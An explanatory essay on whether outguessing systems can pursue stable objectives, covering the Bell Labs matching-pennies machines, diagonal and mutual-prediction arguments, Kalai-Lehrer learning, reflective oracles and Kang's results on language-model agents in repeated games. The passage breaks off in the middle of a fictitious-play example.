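# Whether an AI system built around outguessing others can pursue a stable objective

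## What does it mean for an AI system to be built around outguessing others?

An outguessing system is a machine or program that predicts what another agent will do next and chooses the best response to that prediction. Engineers built early ones in the 1950s to play a simple coin game. The same design can be used wherever one party gains by anticipating another, such as in card games, auctions, or setting prices against a competitor. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that describes such contests, in which the result of each choice depends on what others choose.

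A system of this kind has a given objective, which is the payoff its designers built or trained it to maximise. It may also have a pursued objective, which is the aim that best explains what it does over time and across opponents. There is more reason to distinguish the two here than with a thermostat, because what the system does at any moment depends on what it predicts an opponent will do, and the opponent may be making predictions too.

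### A predictor and a counter

A system built around outguessing others predicts what another player will do and then chooses a counter to that prediction. In the simplest games, choosing the counter is trivial. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a program for a game in which a person and the program each secretly pick 0 or 1. The person wins if the numbers are equal, and the program wins if they differ. If the program predicts that the person will pick û, it plays 1 − û, so it wins exactly the rounds that it predicts correctly.

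The predictor models people as reasoning in steps. A level-0 player expects the opponent to repeat its last move and plays the move that would beat it. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent and responds accordingly, and each higher level responds to the one below. Because the game has only two moves, the choices repeat every four levels, so the program has only four kinds of player to distinguish. It assigns a probability to each kind, updates these probabilities after every round using Bayes' rule, and estimates how readily the person changes level after a win or a loss. The program beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

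A predictor can be much cruder. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), a physics paper, describes a coin-matching game whose program does not model the player's reasoning. It looks at the runs of up to four bits that the player's next choice could complete, finds the one the player has entered most often, and predicts that the player will complete it again. The designers kept the program's memory that short to resemble a human opponent's.

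### The Bell Labs machines

Both programs descend from two machines that David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built from relays at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system. William Poundstone's popular book on prediction calls them "outguessing machines", as Poole notes in *Book review*. Hagelbarger had a practical purpose. The abstract of his 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, suggested that the telephone industry, with its many customers and their changing needs, might want a computer that could adapt to a changing environment.

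*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs how the two machines worked. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations by whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its move, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation it kept a counter, which went up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when changing would have won. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so the opponent's old habits soon stopped affecting it. The machine also stored whether it had won on each of its last two visits to that situation. If it had won both times, it followed the counter; if it had won once, it followed the counter with odds of three to one; and if it had lost both times, it moved at random.

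Tian and colleagues report that the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53 per cent. The margin is small but very unlikely to be luck. A fair coin tossed that many times would rarely exceed half by more than 150 heads, and the machine exceeded half by about 320 wins.

Shannon's machine, which he described in a March 1953 memo, used about half as many relays. Its eight situations described the opponent's play. In one, for example, the person won, played the same again and lost. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reprints the rule. If the person had done the same thing on the last two visits to a situation, the machine moved as though the person would do it a third time. Otherwise it moved at random. Storing two bits of history for each of the eight situations takes sixteen bits, the memory size Poole reports.

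Breazu and colleagues see this change of viewpoint as the main difference between the machines, since Shannon's models the opponent and Hagelbarger's records the results of its own moves. The difference is smaller than it looks, because in a game with two moves, a record of which reply would have won is also a record of what the opponent did. Hagelbarger's machine therefore had a predictor, though no part of it was labelled as one. A modern system that has learnt good replies without a separate model of the opponent can also have a predictor in this sense.

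The Bell Labs engineers built a third machine to umpire between Shannon's and Hagelbarger's, and the two played several thousand games. Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software, with ten matches of 200 plays. Shannon's design won all ten, by 112.8 to 87.2 on average, although Hagelbarger's led three of them after 50 plays, when neither had stored enough plays to predict well. A newer predictor of their own, which searches the whole history for the longest recurring pattern, then beat Shannon's by 113.7 to 86.3, so a machine built to predict its opponents can itself be predictable to another machine.

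How much a predictor can find depends on which patterns it tests for. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) gives the example of a player who writes the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, ... in binary and plays the digits in order. In the long run, every short pattern appears exactly as often as it would with a fair coin, so a machine with sixteen bits of memory would gain nothing, while an opponent who recognized the sequence would win every round.

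### Two games and what theory says about them

Shannon knew that his machine didn't fit the mathematics of the day. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes the opening of the memo, where he remarked that the machine played more like Edgar Allan Poe than John von Neumann. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a character wins at this game by reading the opponent's bodily signs. Von Neumann, a mathematician who founded game theory with Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to play when the opponent may be predicting your moves.

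The coin game is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The matcher's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell sum to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the others. The matcher's best response to heads is heads, and the mismatcher's is tails. No pair of fixed moves satisfies both players, because the loser would have done better by showing the other side of the coin.

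The solution is a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among moves at random with fixed probabilities. Pavlovic and colleagues go through the matcher's reasoning. If she plays tails with a probability *p* below one half, the mismatcher can play tails every time and earn 1 − 2*p* per round on average. If *p* is above one half, he can play heads every time and earn 2*p* − 1. If *p* is exactly one half, he earns nothing on average whatever he plays. The same reasoning leads him to play tails half the time too. When both players choose by tossing a fair coin, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

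Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a solution of this sort. Write u(*p*, *q*) for the first player's average payoff when the two use mixed strategies *p* and *q*. His minimax theorem states:

max over *p* of min over *q* of u(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of u(*p*, *q*) = *v*

On the left, the first player commits to a mixed strategy and the opponent makes the best possible reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. The order matters when moves are fixed, since a matcher gets −1 by committing first and +1 by moving second, but it makes no difference when both players can mix. The value of the game, *v*, is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee against any opponent and that the opponent can prevent the first player from exceeding. *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) derives a value of zero for matching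 pennies from a theorem in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

Hibbard points out in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that a truly random chooser wins half the rounds whatever the opponent does. This guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities, but it fails if the opponent knows how the coin fell. In *Why Markets are Inefficient*, for example, a spy watches one player write down a choice and tells the other. Choosing at random also prevents a player from exploiting a predictable opponent. Against somebody who shows heads every time, a fair coin still earns zero, while Shannon's machine would soon be winning every round.

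Rock-paper-scissors has the same character with one more move. The row player's payoff again comes first.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Paper** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so no move is best overall. Game theorists call strategies that beat each other in a circle non-transitive. In equilibrium, each player chooses each move with probability one third and has an expected payoff of zero.

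Exploitability and regret both measure how far a player falls short. Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against its best counter. A player who throws rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each has an exploitability of 0.1 per round, because an opponent who always throws paper wins 40 rounds in a hundred and loses 30. Regret is how much more the player would have earned by using the best single move throughout against the moves the opponent actually made. A player who throws rock ten times against ten papers scores −10. Throwing scissors every time would have scored +10, so the player's regret is 20.

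### One rule against its own copy

One of the simplest outguessing systems for rock-paper-scissors predicts that the opponent will repeat their last throw, and plays the throw that beats it. Two copies of this system could play each other, with one opening with rock and the other with paper.

| Round | Copy A | Copy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | B |
| 2 | scissors | paper | A |
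| 3 | scissors | rock | B |
| 4 | paper | rock | A |
| 5 | paper | scissors | B |
| 6 | rock | scissors | A |
| 7 | rock | paper | B |

Round 7 has the same throws as round 1, and since each throw depends only on the round before, the six rounds repeat forever. Any opening with two different throws leads to the same cycle. If the copies open with the same throw, they both go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and tie every round.

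Over the six rounds, each copy throws rock, paper and scissors twice each and wins three times. These frequencies match the equilibrium, and the average payoff equals the value of the game. Regret over the full cycle is also zero, because repeating any single throw would have broken even. By these measures, the copies look like two competent equilibrium players.

The result is very different when measured by exploitability. An outsider who knows the rule can win every round. After throwing rock, the outsider expects paper and throws scissors, then expects rock and throws paper, then expects scissors and throws rock. The system loses one point per round, the most the game allows. Copy A could have done the same to copy B if it had predicted anything better than "the same again". Instead, each copy predicts correctly every other round.

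The theory of learning in games covers what happens when the predictor uses more of the past than a single throw. But even the single-throw case is enough to distinguish several things people mean when they call such a system stable.

### Four questions inside the word "stable"

Whether the given objective stays fixed depends only on the payoff. The two copies playing rock-paper-scissors change their throws all the time, but the rules keep a win worth one point. The objective can also change without affecting behavior, since a company might retrain its bidding program on a new measure of profit and find that the program still makes the same bids.

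Play has settled when the players' strategies stop changing, which the technical literature calls last-iterate convergence. Their moves can still vary. A player who chooses each move by tossing a fair coin has a settled strategy, though nobody can predict the next move. Copy A's play never settles, even though anyone can predict its throws.

The average of all play so far settles if it approaches a limit, even if the play itself keeps moving. But a settled average doesn't show how the players' throws line up. Two independent players at equilibrium would tie in a third of their rounds, while the copies, which play rock, paper and scissors with the same frequencies, cycle without ever tying. Anyone facing copy A in the next round will also care more about its next throw than about its average over a thousand rounds.

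The system plays differently against different opponents, even though its program and payoff table stay the same. Against a player who always throws rock, it throws paper from the second round on and wins. Against its copy, its throws repeat in a cycle and it breaks even. Against the outsider who knows its rule, it loses every round. An observer who saw only the throws in the first match could not tell whether the system aims to win, favours paper, or merely aims to beat the opponent's last throw.

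## Can two systems each predict what the other will do?

The outsider beat copy A in every round by working out copy A's next throw and playing the counter. An opponent who knows how a predictor works can beat any predictor this way. Suppose a program predicts which side of a coin the opponent will show, and the opponent has a copy of the program. Before each round, the opponent runs the copy on the record of past play and shows the side it didn't predict, so the program is wrong every time. A cleverer program would do no better, so long as the opponent could also finish running that one before the round began.

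Logicians call this a diagonal argument. Georg Cantor used it to prove that no list can hold every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list, he built a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first place, from the second entry in its second place, and so on down the diagonal, so it is not on the list. Alan Turing later showed in much the same way that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would halt, and then did the opposite.

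### Scriven's chooser and a hidden premise

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, applied the argument to people. He imagined someone choosing among *n* alternatives while a predictor tries to work out the choice. The chooser cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which alternative she gets. She also knows everything the predictor knows about her, and has the time and equipment to work out what follows from it. If the predictor's information implies that she will pick the third alternative, she works this out too and picks another. So the information either implies something false or implies nothing about her choice.

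She could also choose at random among the *n* alternatives, which would hold the predictor to one success in *n*. She does better by duplicating the prediction and contradicting it. If surprising the predictor is worth *u* to her, Scriven puts the gain over random choice at *u*/*n*, which is half the value of a surprise with two alternatives and a twentieth with twenty. She has less power over several predictors at once. With two alternatives, she can be sure of defeating only one predictor, because if two of them predict different choices, one will be right.

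Scriven did not think the predictor could succeed by forecasting percentages. If the predictor concludes that the chooser will pick from the first half of the list *r* per cent of the time, she can do so 100 − *r* per cent of the time. This makes every forecast wrong except 50 per cent, because 100 − *r* is then also 50.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, objected that Scriven had unknowingly assumed that the predictor and the chooser could both have enough time and memory. The predictor's failure means something only if he has enough to finish his calculation, and the chooser succeeds only if she has enough to duplicate it. How much each needs depends on how much calculation the other does. Suppose each needs one more step than the other uses, because each has to simulate the other. If she uses 1,000 steps, he needs 1,001, but then she needs 1,002, and so on,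 so they can't both have enough.

Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that a predictor and a chooser can both do enough calculation against each other the Compatibility Premise, and they saw no reason to accept it. Without it, the outcome depends on who finishes calculating. If the predictor finishes and the chooser doesn't, he predicts her correctly, but if he doesn't finish, he can only guess. Ordinary language makes the premise easy to miss. A predictor could in principle do enough calculation against any given chooser, and a chooser could do enough against any given predictor, but it doesn't follow that both could do enough against each other.

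Scriven could avoid the premise by giving the chooser unlimited time to calculate, but then the predictor can have unlimited time too, and neither ever stops calculating unless the premise is true. The predictor also can't succeed by reversing his prediction at the last moment, because the chooser contradicts his final prediction.

This discussion concerns predictors that are part of the same world as what they predict. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish prediction by a subsystem embedded in the universe from prediction by an observer outside it. An outguessing system is always embedded, and its opponent may be able to reconstruct its forecasts.

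### The side that computes more

Lewis and Richardson compared the two requirements for calculation with the armaments of rival nations, each of which sets its needs by what the other has. Hibbard later proved a theorem about this kind of arms race. In his game an evader *e* produces bits *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, ... and a predictor *p* produces bits *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, .... Each program sees only what the other has produced so far:

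*x*ₙ₊₁ = *e*(*y*₁ *y*₂ ... *y*ₙ) and *y*ₙ₊₁ = *p*(*x*₁ *x*₂ ... *x*ₙ)

Two programs play matching pennies forever. The predictor wins a round if their choices match, and the evader wins otherwise. The predictor learns to predict the evader if there is some round after which it always wins, and the evader learns to evade the predictor if the same is true of the evader.

Any computable increasing function *f* can set a time limit, which a program meets if, from some round on, it produces its *n*th bit in fewer than *f*(*n*) steps. Hibbard proved that for any such limit there is a predictor that learns to predict every evader that meets it, and an evader that learns to evade every predictor that meets it.

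The predictor works by brute force. After *n* rounds, it runs every possible evader program of length *n* or less on the predictions made so far, giving each one *f*(*n* + 1) steps. It discards every program whose output doesn't match what the evader has actually played, then takes the first remaining program in a fixed order and uses that program's next bit as its prediction. The evader's real program is among the candidates once *n* is large enough, and it is never discarded after that. Any program ahead of it in the order can cause at most one more mistake, because a wrong prediction eliminates it. After those mistakes, every prediction is correct. Hibbard gets the winning evader by flipping the predictor's output.

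The two results are consistent because neither winner keeps within the time limit. If programs are strings of bits, there are more than 10³⁰ of length 100 or less, and the predictor has to run them all after 100 rounds. The limit can also be enormous. Hibbard cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe has performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history, and a limit of 2ⁿ steps passes that figure once *n* exceeds 400. The theorem therefore covers advantages that no real system will have over another.

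Hibbard ran experiments to test smaller advantages. His predictor and evader each stored what they learnt about the other's behaviour in a lookup table, whose size represented computing power. The tables usually started at the same size. After each round the winner's table grew and the loser's shrank, and occasional random moves kept the runs from repeating. Across a wide range of settings, one side ended up with all the resources and kept them. When he made random moves more frequent, neither side could keep all the resources.

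Part of the first result follows from the set-up, since a table that grows with each win turns a small lead into a bigger one. The experiments are more informative about contests where winning brings more computation, as it might in trading, than about contests between systems of fixed size. Random moves weaken the link between table size and winning, because a bigger table doesn't help to predict them. They stabilised the division of resources, while the moves themselves became less regular.

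True randomness also matters in the theorem. Bits computed from a hidden starting number still come from a program, and a predictor with enough extra computation will find that program.

### Mutual prediction without a contradiction

In the extreme case, one agent can predict, with little computation, everything another will do, including how it will react to the first agent's plans. *Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how the stronger agent can then treat the weaker one like any other part of the environment, searching for the action that leads to the best outcome once the weaker agent has responded. The weaker agent can fall back on minimax play, which assumes that its opponent will make the best possible counter.

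To gain this advantage, real adversaries must gather enough information to model their target, run the model to get predictions, and find inputs that reliably produce the behaviour they want. In habryka's account, the target can defend itself at each stage by removing adversaries from its surroundings so that they learn less, behaving erratically so that the model takes many more runs to give a useful answer, or ignoring channels that an adversary could easily control. Erratic behaviour serves much the same purpose as the random moves in Hibbard's experiments.

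Two agents can predict each other without contradiction unless one of them uses the prediction about itself to do the opposite. The essay also argues that if one agent can predict another, the second cannot predict the first, because each simulation would have to contain the other without end. But two programs can each contain a full description of the other. A Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program, and neither has to be larger than the other. Agents also don't need to run a complete simulation to reason about one another. Turing's result rules out a method for deciding whether every program halts, but it's often easy to prove that a particular program does. Similarly, when two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, each can correctly predict that the other will keep right, because neither has a reason to do otherwise.

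In matching pennies, one player always has a reason to switch moves, because no pair of definite moves satisfies both. The two can still predict each other correctly if they predict probabilities. A player who correctly expects the other to choose by tossing a fair coin has an accurate forecast but cannot use it to improve their chance of winning.

### A grain of truth

So far the predictor has had either the opponent's program or enough computation to search for it. Players of roughly equal ability usually have only the record of past moves. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, under one condition, such players can all learn to predict one another.

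Their players play the same game repeatedly, see every move, and know their own payoffs. Each starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over the strategies the others might be using. A strategy here is a complete plan that gives the probability of each move after every possible history of play. After every round, the players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, then choose whatever maximises their expected payoff from now on, with later rounds counting for less.

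The condition is that each player's prior contains a grain of truth. Informally, every player must give some positive probability to the strategies that the others are actually using. Formally, any event in the course of play that a player's prior gives zero probability must also have zero probability under the strategies actually in use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players then eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating. This holds for any positive ε, however small, if the game runs long enough.

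The proof starts from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It shows that a Bayesian whose prior doesn't rule out the truth will, given enough data, forecast the future almost as well as someone who knew the true probabilities. A best response to such a forecast is then almost a best response to what the opponent is really doing. When this is true of all the players, they are close to equilibrium.

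*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) explains how a player can learn about opponents who are themselves changing. The player learns about an opponent's whole plan, including how the opponent learns. If the opponent's prior, updating rule and decision rule are all fixed at the start, the plan is fixed too, even though the moves it produces keep changing.

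The two copies that played rock-paper-scissors had priors without a grain of truth. Each was certain that the other would repeat its last throw, but in round 3 copy B threw rock after paper, which copy A had considered impossible. Updating cannot correct a prior that rules out what the other player actually does, and the copies never updated their priors.

The condition holds in some small examples. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) retells one from Kalai and Lehrer that uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a better result in that round whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player believes that the other is following a "grim trigger" strategy, which means cooperating until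 some round *t* or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defecting forever. A player who expects the other to defect in round 50 does best to start defecting in round 49, which is also a grim trigger. So every best response is among the strategies the players were already considering.

It is hard to find a set of strategies that is both large and closed in this way. The set of all strategies includes every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability.

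### Games in which predictable players lose

The diagonal argument also applies to larger sets of strategies. In papers published in 1997 and 2005, the economist John Nachbar proved that, in games such as matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet four reasonable requirements at once. Wyeth and colleagues describe the requirements as follows. First, each player must be able to learn to predict any opponent who uses a strategy from the set. Second, if the set contains a strategy, it must also contain simple variations of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Third, each player must have a nearly best response within the set. Fourth, for every strategy in the set that uses chance, the set must also contain a deterministic strategy that makes only moves the chance-based one would make with at least some minimum probability.

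In matching pennies, the requirements conflict roughly as follows. Take the matcher's best response to her beliefs. By the last requirement, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that makes only moves she would have been willing to make, so given her beliefs it is just as good. By the second requirement, the set contains the mirror image of that strategy, which shows tails whenever she would show heads. Suppose she plays the deterministic strategy and the mismatcher plays its mirror image. If she learned to predict the mirror image, as she is supposed to, she would match it and win. But she loses every round, because it does the opposite of whatever she does. The argument only needs the mirror image to be among the strategies an opponent might use; no player has to run another's program.

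Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with a different argument. They added a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies. Rational players randomise only if heads and tails look exactly equally good, which almost never happens after this change, so each player almost always has a single best move. If both players predicted those moves correctly, one of them would knowingly be making a losing move, which a rational player wouldn't do. The players therefore don't learn to predict each other, and play doesn't converge to an equilibrium.

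In 2022 the economist Thomas Norman narrowed the problem by requiring players to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, rather than after every imaginable history. Kang recounts that this removes Nachbar's obstacle in many games but leaves it in a class that Norman calls MM* games.

The definition compares two numbers for each player *i*. The first is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible to their mixed strategies:

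φᵢ = min over the others' mixed strategies of max over *i*'s strategies of uᵢ

The second is what the player can secure by committing to a single move and letting the others respond in their own best interest. If they have several best responses, the one that is worst for player *i* counts:

Φ*ᵢ = max over *i*'s single moves of min over the others' best responses to that move of uᵢ

A game is MM* if Φ*ᵢ < φᵢ for every player, meaning that each player would do worse by openly committing to one move than by facing opponents who chose the moves worst for that player.

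Matching pennies passes the test. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If the matcher commits to heads, the mismatcher does best by playing tails, and the matcher gets 0. Committing to tails is no better, so Φ* is 0. The mismatcher can hold the matcher to an average of ½ by tossing a fair coin, but no lower, so φ is ½. The mismatcher has the same Φ* and φ. The table adds rock-paper-scissors, with the payoffs used earlier, and two games from Kang's experiments.

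| Game | Player | Φ* (committing to one move) | φ (minmax) | MM*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (1 or 0) | both | 0 | ½ | yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors | both | −1 | 0 | yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | both | 0 | 0 | no |
| Samaritan | helper | 1 | 0 | no |
| Samaritan | recipient | 0 | −2 | no |

In the Samaritan game, a helper decides whether to help and a recipient decides whether to work or shirk. Helping is the helper's better move whatever the recipient does, but a recipient who expects help will shirk, leaving the helper with a payoff of 0. If the helper could credibly commit to refusing, the recipient would prefer to work and the helper would get 1. Being predictable benefits this helper, whereas in matching pennies it only hurts the predictable player.

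### Reflective oracles

Wyeth and colleagues nevertheless proved convergence in matching pennies. They used a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015. It answers questions about programs that can themselves query it. A program can ask whether a particular program, given a particular input, will produce a certain output with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

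That last provision blocks the diagonal argument. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more than 50 per cent likely to output heads, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would always do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, however, the program outputs heads with a probability of exactly one half. This is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random, so its answers are consistent. A forecast of one half also remained correct under Scriven's recipe.

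Players can use the oracle to choose their moves. Suppose a player has worked out the long-run values of two moves, V(α) and V(β), on a scale from 0 to 1. The player describes a program that outputs α with probability ½[V(α) − V(β) + 1] and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than one half. The oracle answers yes if α is better and no if β is better. If the moves are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the player does equally well by following either answer.

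The strategies that programs with access to this oracle can compute form a countable set, which includes every ordinary computable strategy. A single mixture gives weight to all of them, and both that mixture and a best response to it are in the set. So players who start from the mixture have priors with a grain of truth, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to them. In matching pennies, if the players care mostly about the current round, they end up choosing heads and tails with probabilities close to one half. They keep their given objective throughout, but once play has settled, trying to predict each other no longer gives them an advantage.

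The result avoids Nachbar's theorem by dropping the requirement about deterministic strategies. The set contains a strategy that, in round *t*, does the opposite of what the *t*th program on the list would do. Every deterministic strategy is on the list, so this strategy differs from each of them in at least one round. Cantor's construction had been an obstacle to mutual prediction, but Wyeth and colleagues use it here to show that the obstacle doesn't apply. Foster and Young's argument fails because it needs payoffs that can shift by arbitrary real numbers, which the countable set doesn't allow. The oracle also determines what to assume about programs that never halt, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make two moves exactly equal in value.

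The players don't even need to know the game. Ordinary Bayesian players might never explore an unknown game because they judge it too risky, so Wyeth and colleagues instead use players who rely on Thompson sampling. Such a player draws one hypothesis about the world at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts as though it were true for a while, and then draws again. With a suitable oracle, the probability that each player is making a nearly best response approaches 1, even if the players didn't know at the start that they had opponents.

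All of this depends on every player consulting the same oracle. The oracle randomises separately for each question, so players share the probabilities of its answers but not the results of its coin tosses. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for players in general, though they suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Two rival trading firms would have no obvious way to get a common oracle, and the theorem doesn't cover players who consult different ones.

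Nobody could run these players exactly, either. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer but can't determine how close it has come. The theorem proves that consistent mutual prediction is possible in a game designed to frustrate it, but doesn't give a time by which real systems would achieve it.

### A theorem for language models

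Kang's theorem concerns language-model agents, which people already use, playing a repeated game without any special training for it. It gets its result by excluding the MM* games. Kang argues that these agents don't reliably choose the best response to their beliefs, because a language model produces its output partly at random. Kang instead models each agent as drawing one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, in proportion to its current probability, and then choosing the best response to that hypothesis, a method called posterior-sampling best response.

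Acting on one hypothesis instead of the whole range of beliefs can lower an agent's payoff, but Kang proves a limit on the expected loss. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the chance that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs would give different hypotheses. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, that chance is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The limit falls towards zero as the agent becomes surer of its opponent's strategy. The agent only has to tell apart strategies that call for different responses.

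The main theorem is that agents who learn to forecast play, and whose choices eventually come close to best responses, end up playing much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. For agents that sample hypotheses, Kang assumes that each agent considers a finite set of strategies the opponent might be using, that this set includes the opponent's actual strategy, and that the agent eventually identifies that strategy or an equivalent one. These assumptions are strong when independent companies have built the agents, and the guarantee does not cover an opponent whose strategy is missing from the set.

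A second theorem covers outguessing systems in the strict sense, which predict the single most likely next move and play the best response to it, a method known as social chain of thought. If all the players do this and learn to predict the path of play, they eventually reach an equilibrium of the one-round game. It must be an equilibrium in definite moves, because these players never randomise. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, so two such players could never both learn to predict each other in that game.

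The experiments used Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. Two fresh copies played each other in five games, with 20 separate matches for each set-up. Every match lasted at least 200 rounds, and from then on there was a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one, so the players never knew which round would be the last. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the Samaritan game, a coordination game, a game between a seller and a buyer who can't be sure of the quality of the goods, and a pricing game. In the pricing game, two shops can do well by taking turns to run promotions, with a two-round price war as the punishment for promoting out of turn.

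Kang compared three procedures. In the first, the model chose a move with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then responded. In the third, it picked the opponent's likely strategy from a menu, and the procedure then simulated several replies and chose the one that did best. The theory predicts that the second procedure should often be enough to reach some equilibrium of the one-round game. It should generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments, while the third should succeed. This difference should remain when the players have to learn their payoffs from noisy results. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed these predictions.

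The results support the theory under favorable conditions. All five games have an equilibrium in which each player makes a definite move, so none tests what happens when both sides need to be unpredictable. Both players were copies of one model. Kang also designed the menus in the theoretical analysis so that a single wrong prediction would expose a wrong hypothesis. The third procedure adds a menu and a simulated search, so its success is partly due to the scaffolding around the model. The results therefore best support Kang's hope that stable markets can emerge from the reasoning of ordinary AI agents in settings where being predictable doesn't hurt the agents.

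### Agents that also predict themselves

In most of these theories, a player has beliefs about the other players and simply chooses its own moves. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), agents instead have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's own behaviour can then be evidence about another agent's. For example, if two agents are instances of the same underlying model, what one is inclined to do suggests what the other will do.

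This affects the agents' choices as well as their predictions. Suppose two identical copies of an AI agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. On the standard view, each copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so each does better by defecting, and both defect. An agent of the kind that Meulemans and colleagues describe expects its copy to reason as it does, so whichever action it takes, the copy has probably taken the same one. It cooperates because mutual cooperation is better for it than mutual defection. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. It recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, whereas causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects.

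These agents don't in general converge to Nash equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues prove that they converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if their priors contain a grain of truth. In such an equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with that of the others. The framework again relies on reflective oracles to show that such agents are possible in principle. The prior covers every computable universe and gives simpler ones more weight. A universe with similar agents takes less information to describe than one with unrelated agents, so these agents are initially inclined to expect others to resemble them.

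The framework thus explains how agents might reach settled play and also changes what counts as settled. With the same payoffs, an agent could cooperate with its copy and defect against a stranger, and both choices could be part of stable play. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent certain it faced an exact copy would expect a tie whatever it threw, so its forecast would always be right and it would have no one to outguess.

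## What happens when each side keeps countering the other's past play?

Most players have only a record of past moves, without an oracle or a prior that covers every possible opponent. The simplest way to use that record is to look for the opponent's habits and counter them. The two copies that played rock-paper-scissors did this using only the previous throw, and their play repeated every six rounds. A longer record makes the cycle slower and less regular, but in many games play still never settles.

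### Fictitious play

Around 1950 the mathematician George Brown proposed a rule that uses the whole record. In fictitious play, as game theorists call it, each player counts how often the opponent has made each move, treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays the best response to it. Vidal, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, writes *k*(*s*) for the number of times the opponent has played move *s*, so that the player expects *s* next with probability

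Pr(*s*) = *k*(*s*) / (the sum of *k* over all moves)

This forecast assumes that the opponent picks from a fixed mix of moves. When both players use the rule, the assumption is false for both, because each switches moves as soon as a different one becomes the best reply to the other's record.

In matching pennies, the matcher plays the side the mismatcher has shown more often, and the mismatcher plays the side the matcher has shown less often. Suppose both open with heads, and a player repeats the last move whenever the opponent's record is even.

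| Rounds | Matcher | Mismatcher | Winner | Matcher's heads so far | Mismatcher's heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | matcher | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2–3 | heads | tails | mismatcher | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4–7 | tails | tails | matcher | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 8–13 | tails | heads | mismatcher | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| 14–21 | heads | heads | matcher | 11 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| 22–31 | heads | tails | mismatcher | 21 of 31 | 15 of 31 |

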